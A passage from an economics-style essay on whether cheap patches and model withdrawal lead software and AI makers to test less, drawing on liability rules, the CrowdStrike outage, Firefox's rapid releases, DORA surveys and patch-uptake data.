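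A developer with room to grow to $C = 3$ would do so. Total risk would then be 26%, down from 39%, but all of it would be the risk of a fast disaster, which was previously 10%. Because the developer is protected against slow disasters, it accepts more risk of fast ones, which it can't stop. With no limit on capability, it would choose $C = 9$, and the risk of a fast disaster would be 59%.

The effect of withdrawal depends heavily on the split between slow and fast disasters. If $0.4\,C$ came from fast disasters and only $0.1\,C$ from slow ones, perfect withdrawal would raise $S$ only from 2 to 2.5. A developer that understood this would increase $C$ from 1 to 1.5, while one that thought all faults were fixable would increase it much more.

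Gan divides the danger differently, into the hazard of having a model in use and the hazard of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Withdrawing a hosted model can reduce the first, but no fix after release can prevent harm that a model does during training or internal testing. If quick fixes encourage a developer to train stronger models sooner, they add to the training hazard and do nothing to offset the increase.

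A fix that only saves the developer money doesn't raise $S$. Suppose $S$ is really 2, but the developer escapes enough of the consequences to behave as if it were 4. It chooses $C = 3$, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. Trammell gets the same figures for a developer that believes its system is twice as safe as it is. The first developer's choice is due to moral hazard, and better information about the risk wouldn't change it.

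## Who pays for faults found after release

A maker that pays for all the harm its faults cause has good reason to keep testing until another week of testing would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Few makers pay for all of it, and in the testing-time model this matters far more when fixes are cheap.

### When the maker bears only part of the harm

In that model, a week of testing costs $w$ and finds a proportion $b$ of the remaining faults. Each fault left at release costs $f$ to fix and does harm $h$ before the fix is in place. Suppose the maker bears only a share $s$ of the harm, through compensation, fines or lost sales. It then stops testing when the number of faults left is

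$$\frac{w}{b(f+s\,h)}$$

The best number for everyone together is $w/(b(f+h))$, so the maker's choice multiplies the harm by

$$\frac{f+h}{f+s\,h}$$

The table uses the same product as before, with 100 faults at the start, $w/b$ equal to $500,000 and $30,000 of harm per fault. Total cost includes testing, fixes and the harm to everyone.

| Maker's share of harm | Faults left, $20,000 fix | Harm | Total cost | Faults left, $2,000 fix | Harm | Total cost |
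|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | $300,000 | $1.65m | 15.6 | $469,000 | $1.43m |
| 50% | 14.3 | $429,000 | $1.69m | 29.4 | $882,000 | $1.55m |
| 20% | 19.2 | $577,000 | $1.79m | 62.5 | $1,875,000 | $2.24m |
| 0% | 25.0 | $750,000 | $1.94m | 100 | $3,000,000 | $3.20m |

Ford pays for its own recalls, which gives it a strong reason to look for cracked fuel injectors before it sells a car, whether or not anyone can sue. A cheap patch removes that reason and leaves only the maker's share of the harm, $s\,h$. When the maker bears 20% of the harm, the harm is 1.9 times the best level if a fix costs $20,000, 4 times if it costs $2,000, and 5 times ($1/s$) if it is free.

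Cheaper fixes can even raise the total cost. In the 20% row, cutting the cost of a fix from $20,000 to $2,000 saves the maker about $590,000, but everyone else loses about $1.04 million more than before. With these numbers, the maker has to bear about 36% of the harm before cheaper fixes reduce the total cost. The threshold would be different for another product, so judging whether cheaper fixes help requires a rough estimate of how much of the harm real makers bear.

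### Liability caps

Software vendors usually limit their liability by contract. The standard clause for hosted software caps it at what the customer paid over a set period, typically the previous 12 months, according to CIO Dive. Many companies negotiate a multiple of that amount, but many large ones don't negotiate at all. CrowdStrike's standard terms limit liability to "fees paid", so a customer can't expect more than a refund, a lawyer told Business Insider. AI companies use similar clauses. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, so the limit for a free ChatGPT user was $100.

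A liability cap makes the vendor's share of the loss smallest for the worst faults. Suppose a customer pays $1 million a year and can recover up to that amount. If a fault costs the customer $500,000, the vendor may have to pay all of it, but if the fault costs $100 million, the vendor pays at most 1%. Once the loss passes $1 million, the vendor owes nothing more, however large the loss becomes. A vendor that considered only its contracts would therefore put too little effort into preventing rare disasters.

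Customers may be better off with a cap on the vendor's liability. They know what an hour of downtime would cost them, and they can keep backups or buy insurance. A vendor that had to cover an airline's losses would also charge the airline a lot more. But a cap is only a good deal for customers if they can judge how careful the vendor is, and they rarely see its testing. A cap also doesn't benefit people who never bought the software but are harmed by its faults.

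### What the CrowdStrike outage cost, and whom

CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft about $5.4 billion in direct losses, according to Parametrix, an insurance services firm. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives average losses ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The $5.4 billion estimate excludes smaller companies and everyone who relied on a company whose computers had crashed.

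Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its loss from the outage at $500 million. In a letter to Delta's lawyer, CrowdStrike (2024) replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the "single-digit millions". Even a payment of $9 million would cover less than 2% of the loss Delta claimed.

In the letter, CrowdStrike also asked why Delta's competitors had recovered much faster and why Delta had turned down free help on site. These questions are self-serving, but the length of an outage does depend partly on how well the customer has prepared. If CrowdStrike had to pay for every hour that Delta's systems were down, Delta would have less reason to prepare, which is moral hazard on the customer's side.

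Insurance covered some of the losses, but Parametrix expected it to pay for no more than 10% to 20% of them, because many companies had agreed to absorb large losses themselves and policy limits were low. United Airlines, for example, had to absorb the first $50 million before its cyber insurance began to pay (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026). United says that seven of its insurers paid and one, Homesite, refused (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite alleges that United had already recovered money from third parties and was trying to collect twice. An insurance payment helps the customer, but it gives CrowdStrike no more reason to test unless the insurer can recover the money from CrowdStrike.

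### The lawsuits

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let it pursue much of the case, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The surviving claims include gross negligence and unauthorised access to Delta's computers, ch-aviation reported. The parties were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) filed its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026. Courts are often unwilling to enforce a liability cap against a claim of gross negligence, so a win for Delta could make vendors bear a much larger share of the harm from their worst mistakes.

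Passengers sought compensation from CrowdStrike for new flights, hotel rooms, missed work and other costs, but a federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, 2025, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state-law claims related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the judge applied it to an airline's software supplier. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on May 20 without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

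According to View from the Wing's *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, part of the argument for applying the 1978 law was that liability could change how vendors work and what they charge, and so affect airline services. Supporters of liability would agree that it changes how vendors work, since that is why they want it.

Delta's passengers may be more likely to win against Delta itself. In January 2026 a judge revived some of their claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). But Delta would pay anything they win, and CrowdStrike would bear the loss only if Delta could recover the money from it.

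CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, saying the company had concealed inadequate testing. They alleged that executives had created a culture of putting speed first to maximise profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026), which would be close to moral hazard. A judge dismissed the case in January 2026, as Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reported. The judge was deciding whether the shareholders had a plausible case that executives misled investors, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the testing was good enough.

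### What CrowdStrike paid

CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial" and says its insurance will cover them entirely. In the quarter ending April 30, 2026, it recorded $18.1 million of other expenses connected with the outage and related matters, net of insurance. If it had spent that much in each of the seven quarters after the outage, the total would be about $127 million, or 2.4% of Parametrix's estimate of the harm. This rough figure leaves out the special deals CrowdStrike offered its customers, and Delta's case could still add a great deal. Much of the money may have gone to lawyers, but the expense affects CrowdStrike's incentives in the same way whoever receives it.

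The outage also damaged CrowdStrike's reputation. Its shares fell by more than 35% in under three weeks, according to Kiplinger's *CrowdStrike Fires Back at Delta*. The company had been worth a little over $80 billion, so its shareholders lost nearly $30 billion on paper, more than five times the harm Parametrix estimated. Some of that loss was probably due to a fall in the wider stock market.

The damage doesn't seem to have lasted. In November 2026 CrowdStrike reported quarterly revenue 28% higher than a year earlier, and its chief executive called it the best quarter in the company's history, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Executives at other software companies can see that a vendor may survive a public failure and keep growing, which probably makes them worry less about their own companies' reputations.

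Reputation is also a poor deterrent against less visible faults. The public knew which company had crashed the computers in July 2024, but someone whose identity is stolen may never find out which of a dozen companies leaked the data, in which case no vendor loses a sale.

### When the vendor runs the software

If the price of fixes stays the same, a vendor that bears more of the harm from defects tests more. Hosting software on its own computers also makes a vendor bear more of the cost of defects, but in *Patching the Cloud* the vendor responds by releasing earlier and with more defects. These results seem to conflict because hosting also changes other things.

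An example using the testing-time model shows the same pattern. Suppose a vendor whose customers run the software bears 20% of the harm, a fix costs $20,000 and each fault does $30,000 of harm. Each fault then costs the vendor $26,000, so it tests for 16.5 weeks and leaves 19 faults. If the vendor hosts the software instead, its share of the harm rises to 50%, but a fix costs $2,000 and each fault does $10,000 of harm, because one change reaches every user at once. Each fault then costs the vendor $7,000, so it tests for 3.4 weeks and leaves 71 faults. Total harm rises from $577,000 to $714,000.

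If the hosted vendor had to bear all the harm, it would leave 42 faults. The example therefore suggests that bearing a larger share of the losses may not be enough to make up for much cheaper fixes, not that liability fails to restore testing.

In the published model, the vendor also chooses what proportion of defects to patch. After patching, the hosted vendor's software still has more defects than software that customers run themselves, but *Patching the Cloud* finds that even this number may be lower than would be best for society. An AI company that releases earlier because it hosts its own model therefore isn't necessarily testing too little, though losses to third parties could change that conclusion.

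### What the law changes

Several new laws bear on who pays for faults in software and AI, or on what makers have to do about them.

| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for injury, and for damage to private property or data, without proof of negligence | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents; meet security standards and supply free security updates | Reporting from September 11, 2026; the rest from December 11, 2027 |
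| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | For the models with the greatest risks: test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | For large developers of the most advanced models: publish a safety framework, report on new models and report critical incidents | January 1, 2026 |

Of these, the Product Liability Directive does the most to raise $s$. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet, and doesn't let contracts exclude or cap the maker's liability. Makers can no longer escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if they still control the software and the defect comes from an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that releases early and plans to patch therefore remains liable for injuries that occur before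 the patch.

The directive would have done little about the CrowdStrike outage, however. It compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't have helped Delta. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so stranded passengers couldn't have used it to recover their hotel bills. A maker can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the available scientific and technical knowledge, although EU countries may restrict this defence. The defence could be important for AI models, whose faults are often hard to find before release. It should weaken once people find the fault in use, because knowledge gained after release also counts while the maker still controls the product.

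The Cyber Resilience Act works mainly through duties to fix and to tell. From December 2027, makers will generally have to support a product with security updates for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. This stops them from abandoning a faulty product, but cheap patches make the duty inexpensive, so by itself it gives them little reason to test more. The act also forbids them to release a product with known exploitable flaws. That sets a minimum for testing, but a weak one, since a maker that doesn't look for flaws won't know about many. The act mostly leaves out software that a vendor only hosts. (Users who don't install updates are a separate problem, which a duty to supply them can't solve.)

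Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires AI developers to compensate the people their models harm. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for the companies subject to its main duties, since they all have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both laws penalize developers for breaking the rules, whether or not anyone is hurt, so a developer that follows the rules and still causes harm isn't fined.

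The two AI laws may do more by making testing visible. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach to serious risks and to summarise its assessment of those risks when it releases a new model. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Customers, insurers and courts could then see when a developer has tested less than it promised. Holmstrom showed that even imperfect information about a hidden action can help both sides, and this result applies here if somebody uses the information.

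### Whether liability deters useful releases

Makers often object that more liability would delay or prevent products that do a lot of good. The testing-time model supports a version of this objection. In the model so far, the maker counts everything people lose by waiting for the product. In practice, a maker collects only part of a product's value, and the rest goes to customers and others.

Suppose a week of testing costs $50,000 in total, including losses from waiting, but the maker bears only $25,000 of that. If a fix costs $2,000 and the maker pays for all the harm from faults, it tests too long, because it gets only half the benefit of releasing sooner. It releases about seven weeks late, with 7.8 faults left when 15.6 would be best. Making it pay for 47% of the harm would lead it to test for the right length of time.

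This is a good argument against full liability for a product that benefits many people who don't pay for it, which could include some AI models, but it doesn't justify a share of 2%. In the example, a maker with that share would test for less than half a week and leave 96 of the 100 faults, even if waiting a week cost it only $25,000. The argument is also weaker for deaths and injuries that the maker could have prevented cheaply, since stronger liability for those need not delay a release much.

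Liability may also fail to make a company more careful if the company can't pay. A developer worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm bears at most 1% of it, even if it is liable for all of it. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge the careless ones more. For harm on that scale, rules about what a developer must do before release seem more promising than compensation afterwards.

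### How weak rules can backfire

Safety rules can also make a product less safe if they apply to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, the developer first raises the product's safety to $\beta_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $\beta_1$. They share revenue proportional to the final level of safety, and each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

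Suppose revenue equals the product's safety, $\beta_1$, and the developer and the specialist split it equally. The developer contributes $\beta_0$ of that safety at a cost of $\beta_0^2$, and the specialist contributes the rest at a cost of $(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, when the product is already at 0.5. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist will still raise safety to 0.4 to comply. The developer then earns $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ with no costs, which is more than before, so it stops contributing. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the specialist's profit falls to 0.04. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety.

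A stronger rule that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both would have liked this arrangement without a rule, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires whenever the two companies share revenue in this version of the model, and that some rule covering both companies makes the product safer and leaves both better off.

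The backfiring effect depends on customers paying for safety, which is why the companies provide any safety without regulation. If most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers, the companies may provide very little, and even a weak rule could be an improvement. The effect also requires the developer to be sure that the specialist will comply. A specialist that can't repair a fault deep inside the model might abandon the product, and then the developer would earn nothing.

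The model is more useful for deciding whom to regulate than whether to regulate. The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models and, on a later timetable, on companies that build high-risk systems with them. This is roughly the arrangement that works best in the model. A law that placed no duties on the developer and required only hospitals' software suppliers to fix the mistakes of the developer's AI model would be much closer to the arrangement that backfires.

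## Fast release and quality in software, games and cars

Web companies are a good place to check the second premise, that cheap fixes lead makers to test less, because they have been able to repair their products cheaply for longer than almost any other kind of maker.

### "Move fast and break things"

In 2012 posters all over Facebook's campus read "Move fast. Break things" and "Done is better than perfect", according to Fortune (2012). That February, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the slogan in a letter to investors. He wrote in *Letter From Mark Zuckerberg, Continued* that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. He added that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Snopes confirms this wording in *Did Mark Zuckerberg Say, ‘Move Fast And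 Break Things’?*

Facebook dropped the slogan at its developer conference in 2014. *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (Hoffmann, 2014) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that breaking things hadn't made the company faster "because we had to slow down to fix these bugs". The new slogan was "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). Business Insider reported that he said this would keep the company moving forward "even if we move a little bit slower upfront". The news agency AP pointed out that Facebook had also lost time by backtracking on features that didn't work or that users disliked.

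In the testing-time model's terms, Facebook had underestimated $f$, the cost of fixing a fault. Copying a patch to its servers cost almost nothing, but an engineer who spends a day fixing a bug isn't building anything new. Once the company noticed this, it shifted some of its care back to before release, as a maker that responds to repair costs should. However, this is an executive's account of his own company, not a measurement of its testing.

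The reason Zuckerberg gave in 2014 was that bugs slowed Facebook down, not that they harmed users. That reasoning justifies spending some money to prevent bugs that take the site down, because they slow the engineers. But it gave Facebook no new reason to look for features that expose people's data, since those may not slow anyone down.

### The rule that late fixes cost 100 times more

An older generation of software engineers would have expected Facebook's trouble, because they learned that a fault can cost up to 100 times more to fix after release than at the start of a project. If that were true of most modern software, few fixes would be cheap, and there would be little reason to worry that cheap fixes make developers less careful.

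Before testing the rule on 171 projects, Menzies and colleagues looked for the evidence behind it and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work. The book used data from four companies in the 1970s, and the first report of the effect dates from 1976, when programmers still used punched cards. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM later reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects, but nobody can check these figures because the engineers didn't provide the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center, by contrast, some kinds of non-critical fault took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

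The finding of no effect in the 171 projects has a weakness too. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a way of planning and logging work that came from the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers argue that it monitors a project without changing it much. Still, teams that log every fault are probably more orderly than most, which may make late faults easier for them to fix.

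The old rule and the new result could both be right about different products, since the 171 projects provide little evidence about the cost of getting a repair to each copy. A 1995 report on Nortel, a telephone equipment maker, found that patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it during system testing. Even if the rule is badly wrong for a web page, it may still be roughly right for a cracked fuel injector.

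Beliefs about the rule also affect testing. In small surveys by Menzies and colleagues, working engineers and researchers tended to agree with the rule. If managers believe it, they will test more than the true cost of repairs would justify. This extra testing may protect users if the company ignores users' losses.

### Firefox's faster releases

In March 2011 Mozilla stopped releasing a major version of its web browser, Firefox, about once a year, and soon began releasing one every six weeks to keep up with Google's browser, Chrome. Mozilla could already patch Firefox before the switch, so comparing the two periods can show the effect of releasing faster, but not the effect of gaining the ability to patch. The switch is still an unusually good case to study because Mozilla's records of faults and tests are public and cover both periods.

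To make the faster schedule tolerable, Mozilla began putting each version through three trial channels before releasing it to everyone else. The channels had roughly 100,000, 1 million and 10 million people, in that order. Developers switched off features that weren't ready and left them for a later version. Firefox also automatically sent Mozilla crash reports from every channel, which helped its staff decide what to fix first.

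Several studies have examined the change. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared crashes and crash-related bugs across versions released in 2010 and 2011 in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012 in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*. Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt (2014) followed bug reports from 2009 to 2013 in *Do Rapid Releases Affect Bug Reopening?*

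| | Slow releases | Six-week releases | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a bug | 16 days | 6 days | Khomh and colleagues |
| Median test runs per day | 51 | 127 | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| Different tests run on a version | Almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 100 (Firefox 12) | Mäntylä and colleagues |
| People testing a version | 1,900 (Firefox 4) | 34 at most | Mäntylä and colleagues |
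| Bugs reopened after a fix | 12.6% | 13.5% | Souza and colleagues |

After Mozilla moved to shorter release cycles, its testers ran more tests per day but far fewer different ones, so whether it tested less depends on the measure. A Mozilla quality engineer told Mäntylä and colleagues that "we've had to cut the fat" and concentrate on the areas most likely to fail, which the engineer considered a strength of the new system. Part of the recorded drop in different tests occurred because Mozilla automated its tests of different language versions, and those tests then disappeared from the database. But the number of different tests per day was lower under the new system even after the researchers adjusted for shorter release cycles and the passage of time. The increase in test runs came entirely from the shorter cycles.

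The loss of volunteer testers probably mattered more. They had tried Firefox on a wide range of computers, and the engineer said it was harder to build a large community under the new schedule. As a result, Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers". Mozilla doesn't seem to have wanted this, since it nearly doubled its team of contract testers.

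Firefox 10 was an exception, which Mozilla supported for 54 weeks for companies that didn't want constant upgrades. Mozilla tested it much more than the versions around it. This is consistent with a maker testing more when faults will stay in use longer, but Mozilla also had to keep testing Firefox 10 for about nine times as long as the other versions.

Khomh and colleagues found no significant difference between Firefox's faster and slower releases in crashes per day, or in crash-related bugs reported per day after release. The faster releases crashed sooner after people started them, but the researchers couldn't tell whether weaker testing or a few unusually bad bugs were responsible. Developers fixed bugs more quickly under the faster schedule, but fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during the testing period.

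Even a small fall in the share of bugs fixed can cancel a large gain in speed. Suppose developers fixed 60% of bugs after 16 days and the other 40% troubled users for a year, so that the average bug lasted 156 days. If fixes then took only 6 days but developers fixed about 58% of bugs, the average would still be 156 days. Firefox's users probably did better than this, because developers tend to fix the worst bugs first and high-priority bugs got faster fixes after the switch.

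Mozilla's developers are a fairly clear case of risk compensation. Before 2011, they had to test each change thoroughly because a broken change in the main code disrupted everyone's work. Mozilla then created a separate copy of the code for new changes, where people called sheriffs quickly removed any change that broke it. Mozilla told developers in its guidance that if they never broke this copy, they were "running too many tests before landing" (submitting a change). Early removals roughly tripled as a share of resolved bugs, while later removals fell by about half or more.

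In *Rapid Releases and Patch Backouts*, Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt (2015) credit the separate copy, the sheriffs and better testing tools with making the release process more stable. Developers took less care over each change, but faults could be easily fixed before release, so the extra ones mostly took up Mozilla's time. Carelessness doesn't explain all of the early removals, since better tools caught more faults and Mozilla was supporting more products.

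### Do teams that release often have fewer failures?

DORA, a research group within Google Cloud since 2018, surveys software professionals about how often they release changes and how often those releases fail. Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, writes in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that the 2013 results were a surprise. Teams could release several times a day, and reliability seemed to require smaller, far more frequent releases. One would expect the opposite if speed came at the expense of quality.

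Small releases may well reduce failures, since it's easier to find a fault in five changed lines than in five thousand. But teams that release daily also tend to have automated tests, good monitoring and software made of parts that they can change separately. Kim describes these as necessary for frequent release, and any of them could make a team more reliable however often it releases. A team that released daily without them might break things more often.

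DORA's measure of failure also favours frequent release. Its "change fail rate" is the share of releases that need immediate repair, such as a rollback. Suppose a team makes 100 changes and each has a 1% chance of breaking something. If it releases them one at a time, about 1% of its releases fail, but if it releases all 100 together, that release has a 63% chance of failing ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). The team expects one broken change either way, so a much lower change fail rate needn't mean users see fewer faults.

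Comparisons between companies have similar problems. An earlier study found that Firefox, before it switched to faster releases, fixed bugs a median of 16 days faster than the more frequently released Chrome, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. But when Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox before and after the switch, they found that it fixed bugs faster with frequent releases. They also mention Escrow.com, where defects fell by 70% after the company moved to two-week cycles, but it adopted several other methods and reorganised its teams at the same time.

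### More code from AI

AI coding tools have made it much easier to produce changes, which puts more pressure on testing. DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025 and found that those who used AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning more failed releases and unplanned repairs. In its 2024 survey, more AI use was associated with slower delivery and more instability.

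According to the 2025 summary, AI "increases" instability. RedMonk (2025) quotes a more careful passage, in which the two are "associated" when comparing people with the same traits, environment and processes. Teams that adopted AI eagerly may have been less cautious to begin with, and the survey results can be adjusted only for differences covered by its questions.

DORA suggests that teams have sped up while the systems around them haven't changed enough to manage the extra work safely. This can happen even if nobody cuts testing, because a team that does the same amount of testing on twice as many changes tests each change half as much.

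DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), cites it for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both figures can describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, and AI is supposed to increase it. The post also cites the report's financial model, in which the change failure rate rises only from 5% to 6%. Even then, a team that doubled its output from 100 changes a month to 200 would see its monthly failures rise from 5 to 12.

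Some companies have responded by strengthening their checks. After using AI to more than double its monthly code changes, Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). It evidently didn't think better rollbacks alone were enough.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells tools for running such tests. Teams were running more checks than before, and the success rate on their main code had recovered from a five-year low. Like Facebook in 2014, they seem to have taken more care once broken code slowed them down. However, these figures cover only faults that tests caught before release,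 so they don't show how many reached users.

None of this isolates the effect of cheap fixes, because AI makes it cheaper to write new features and tests as well as repairs.

### Games and cars that gained updates

A better test would use a type of product that was once hard to fix after release but no longer is, such as video games. Until consoles went online, mostly in the 2000s, a fault on a disc or cartridge usually stayed there. Now a studio can release a patch on launch day and more in the following months.

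No good study seems to have measured whether studios test less before launch because they can patch games later, though there are plenty of anecdotes. Sony removed *Cyberpunk 2077* from its PlayStation store in December 2020, about a week after the game's release, and offered refunds because it ran so badly. The studio fixed it with patches, and it returned to the store six months later. This shows that a studio can survive a very poor launch, but not that it would have tested more if patches had been impossible.

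Reviews and sales don't help much in judging the quality of games as shipped on disc, since critics often play a game with its first patches installed. Researchers could instead install old and new games from their original discs, keep the consoles offline and count the crashes per hour of play. They would have to adjust for size, because modern games are far bigger and have more that can go wrong. The test would also leave out the patches that most players have installed.

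Over-the-air updates have given carmakers a similar ability, at least for faults in software, and owners could benefit greatly. GAO found that dealers repaired 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 within 15 months. If they did so at a steady pace, the average car had the fault for 9.8 of those months. Suppose an over-the-air update instead reached 95% of cars at a steady pace during the first month, and the rest never got it. The average car would then have the fault for 1.2 of the 15 months. A carmaker could release eight times as many such faults without increasing the total time its owners were exposed to them, so owners might be better off even if it tested much less.

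That calculation holds only if the update works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen the safeguards on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the fix over the air. In April 2024 the safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the fix was adequate.

There also seems to be no good evidence on whether carmakers now release worse software. Recall numbers can't settle the question, because a carmaker that can carry out a recall almost for free has less reason to resist one, so recalls could become more common even if new cars were no worse. The statistics also count a car that updates itself overnight the same as one that needs a new fuel injector.

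Faults in the first 90 days of ownership would be a better measure. Researchers could compare software with mechanical parts in the same models, before and after makers could update the software remotely. If only the software got worse, cheap fixes could be the reason, but so could the fact that cars now contain much more software. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare similar features, such as touchscreens, between makers that could update them remotely and makers that couldn't.

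## Delays between a patch and its installation

An over-the-air update protects a driver only after the car installs it, and the same is true of software patches in general. If the patch fixes an ordinary bug, installing it late means the program crashes a few more times. Delay is more serious with a security flaw because attackers look for unpatched machines.

### The life of a security flaw

A security flaw begins when a programmer writes faulty code, usually without noticing, and it may stay in the product for years before somebody discovers it. If the finder reports it privately, the maker can prepare a patch before the flaw becomes public. If an attacker finds it first, attacks can begin before any patch exists. Once the patch is out, users install it over weeks or years, and the danger ends only when somebody patches or retires the last vulnerable machine.

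| | Heartbleed | The WannaCry flaw | Log4j | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected software | OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | File sharing in Windows | Log4j, which records events in Java programs | PHP, a language for building websites |
| Oldest affected version | 2012 | 2001 or earlier | 2013 | 2012 |
| First patch | April 7, 2014 | March 14, 2017 | December 10, 2021 | October 21, 2026 |
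| First known attack | Within a day of the patch | Years before the patch | December 1, 2021 | October 17, 2026 |

In three of these four cases, someone exploited or tried to exploit the flaw before the patch came out, so even a user who installs every patch immediately can be exposed for a time.

### Exposure for one user and for a population

For a security flaw, a user's exposure window runs from the day somebody is able to attack the flaw to the day that user installs the patch. Suppose the maker publishes a patch $d$ days after attacks become possible, and $U(t)$ is patch uptake $t$ days after that. The average exposure window across all users is

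$$\bar{T} = d + \int_0^\infty \bigl(1-U(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The integral adds up, day by day, the share of machines that still lack the patch.

Suppose a flaw affects 1,000 machines and the maker writes a patch in one day. Half the machines install it immediately, and the other half take another 30 days. Exposure is 1,000 machine-days before the patch and 15,000 after it, for a total of 16,000. Without a patch, the total over the same 31 days would be 31,000. If attacks come at a steady rate, 52% of the harm that would have occurred without a patch still occurs, even though the maker wrote one in a day.

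The maker would save only 1,000 machine-days by writing the patch instantly, but 7,500 by getting the slow half to install it in 15 days.

### How long installation takes

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm began spreading through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. During those 59 days, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published a US National Security Agency tool for exploiting the flaw. The worm used this tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom.

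The WannaCry worm disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). The health service's IT body had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to patch. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch.

Website operators responded much faster to Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly for *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) and estimated that the flaw initially affected 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. Two days after disclosure, 11% were still vulnerable. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

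Some patched sites were still in danger, because an attacker who had already copied a site's private key could keep using it. Only 10% of the sites that were vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the same key.

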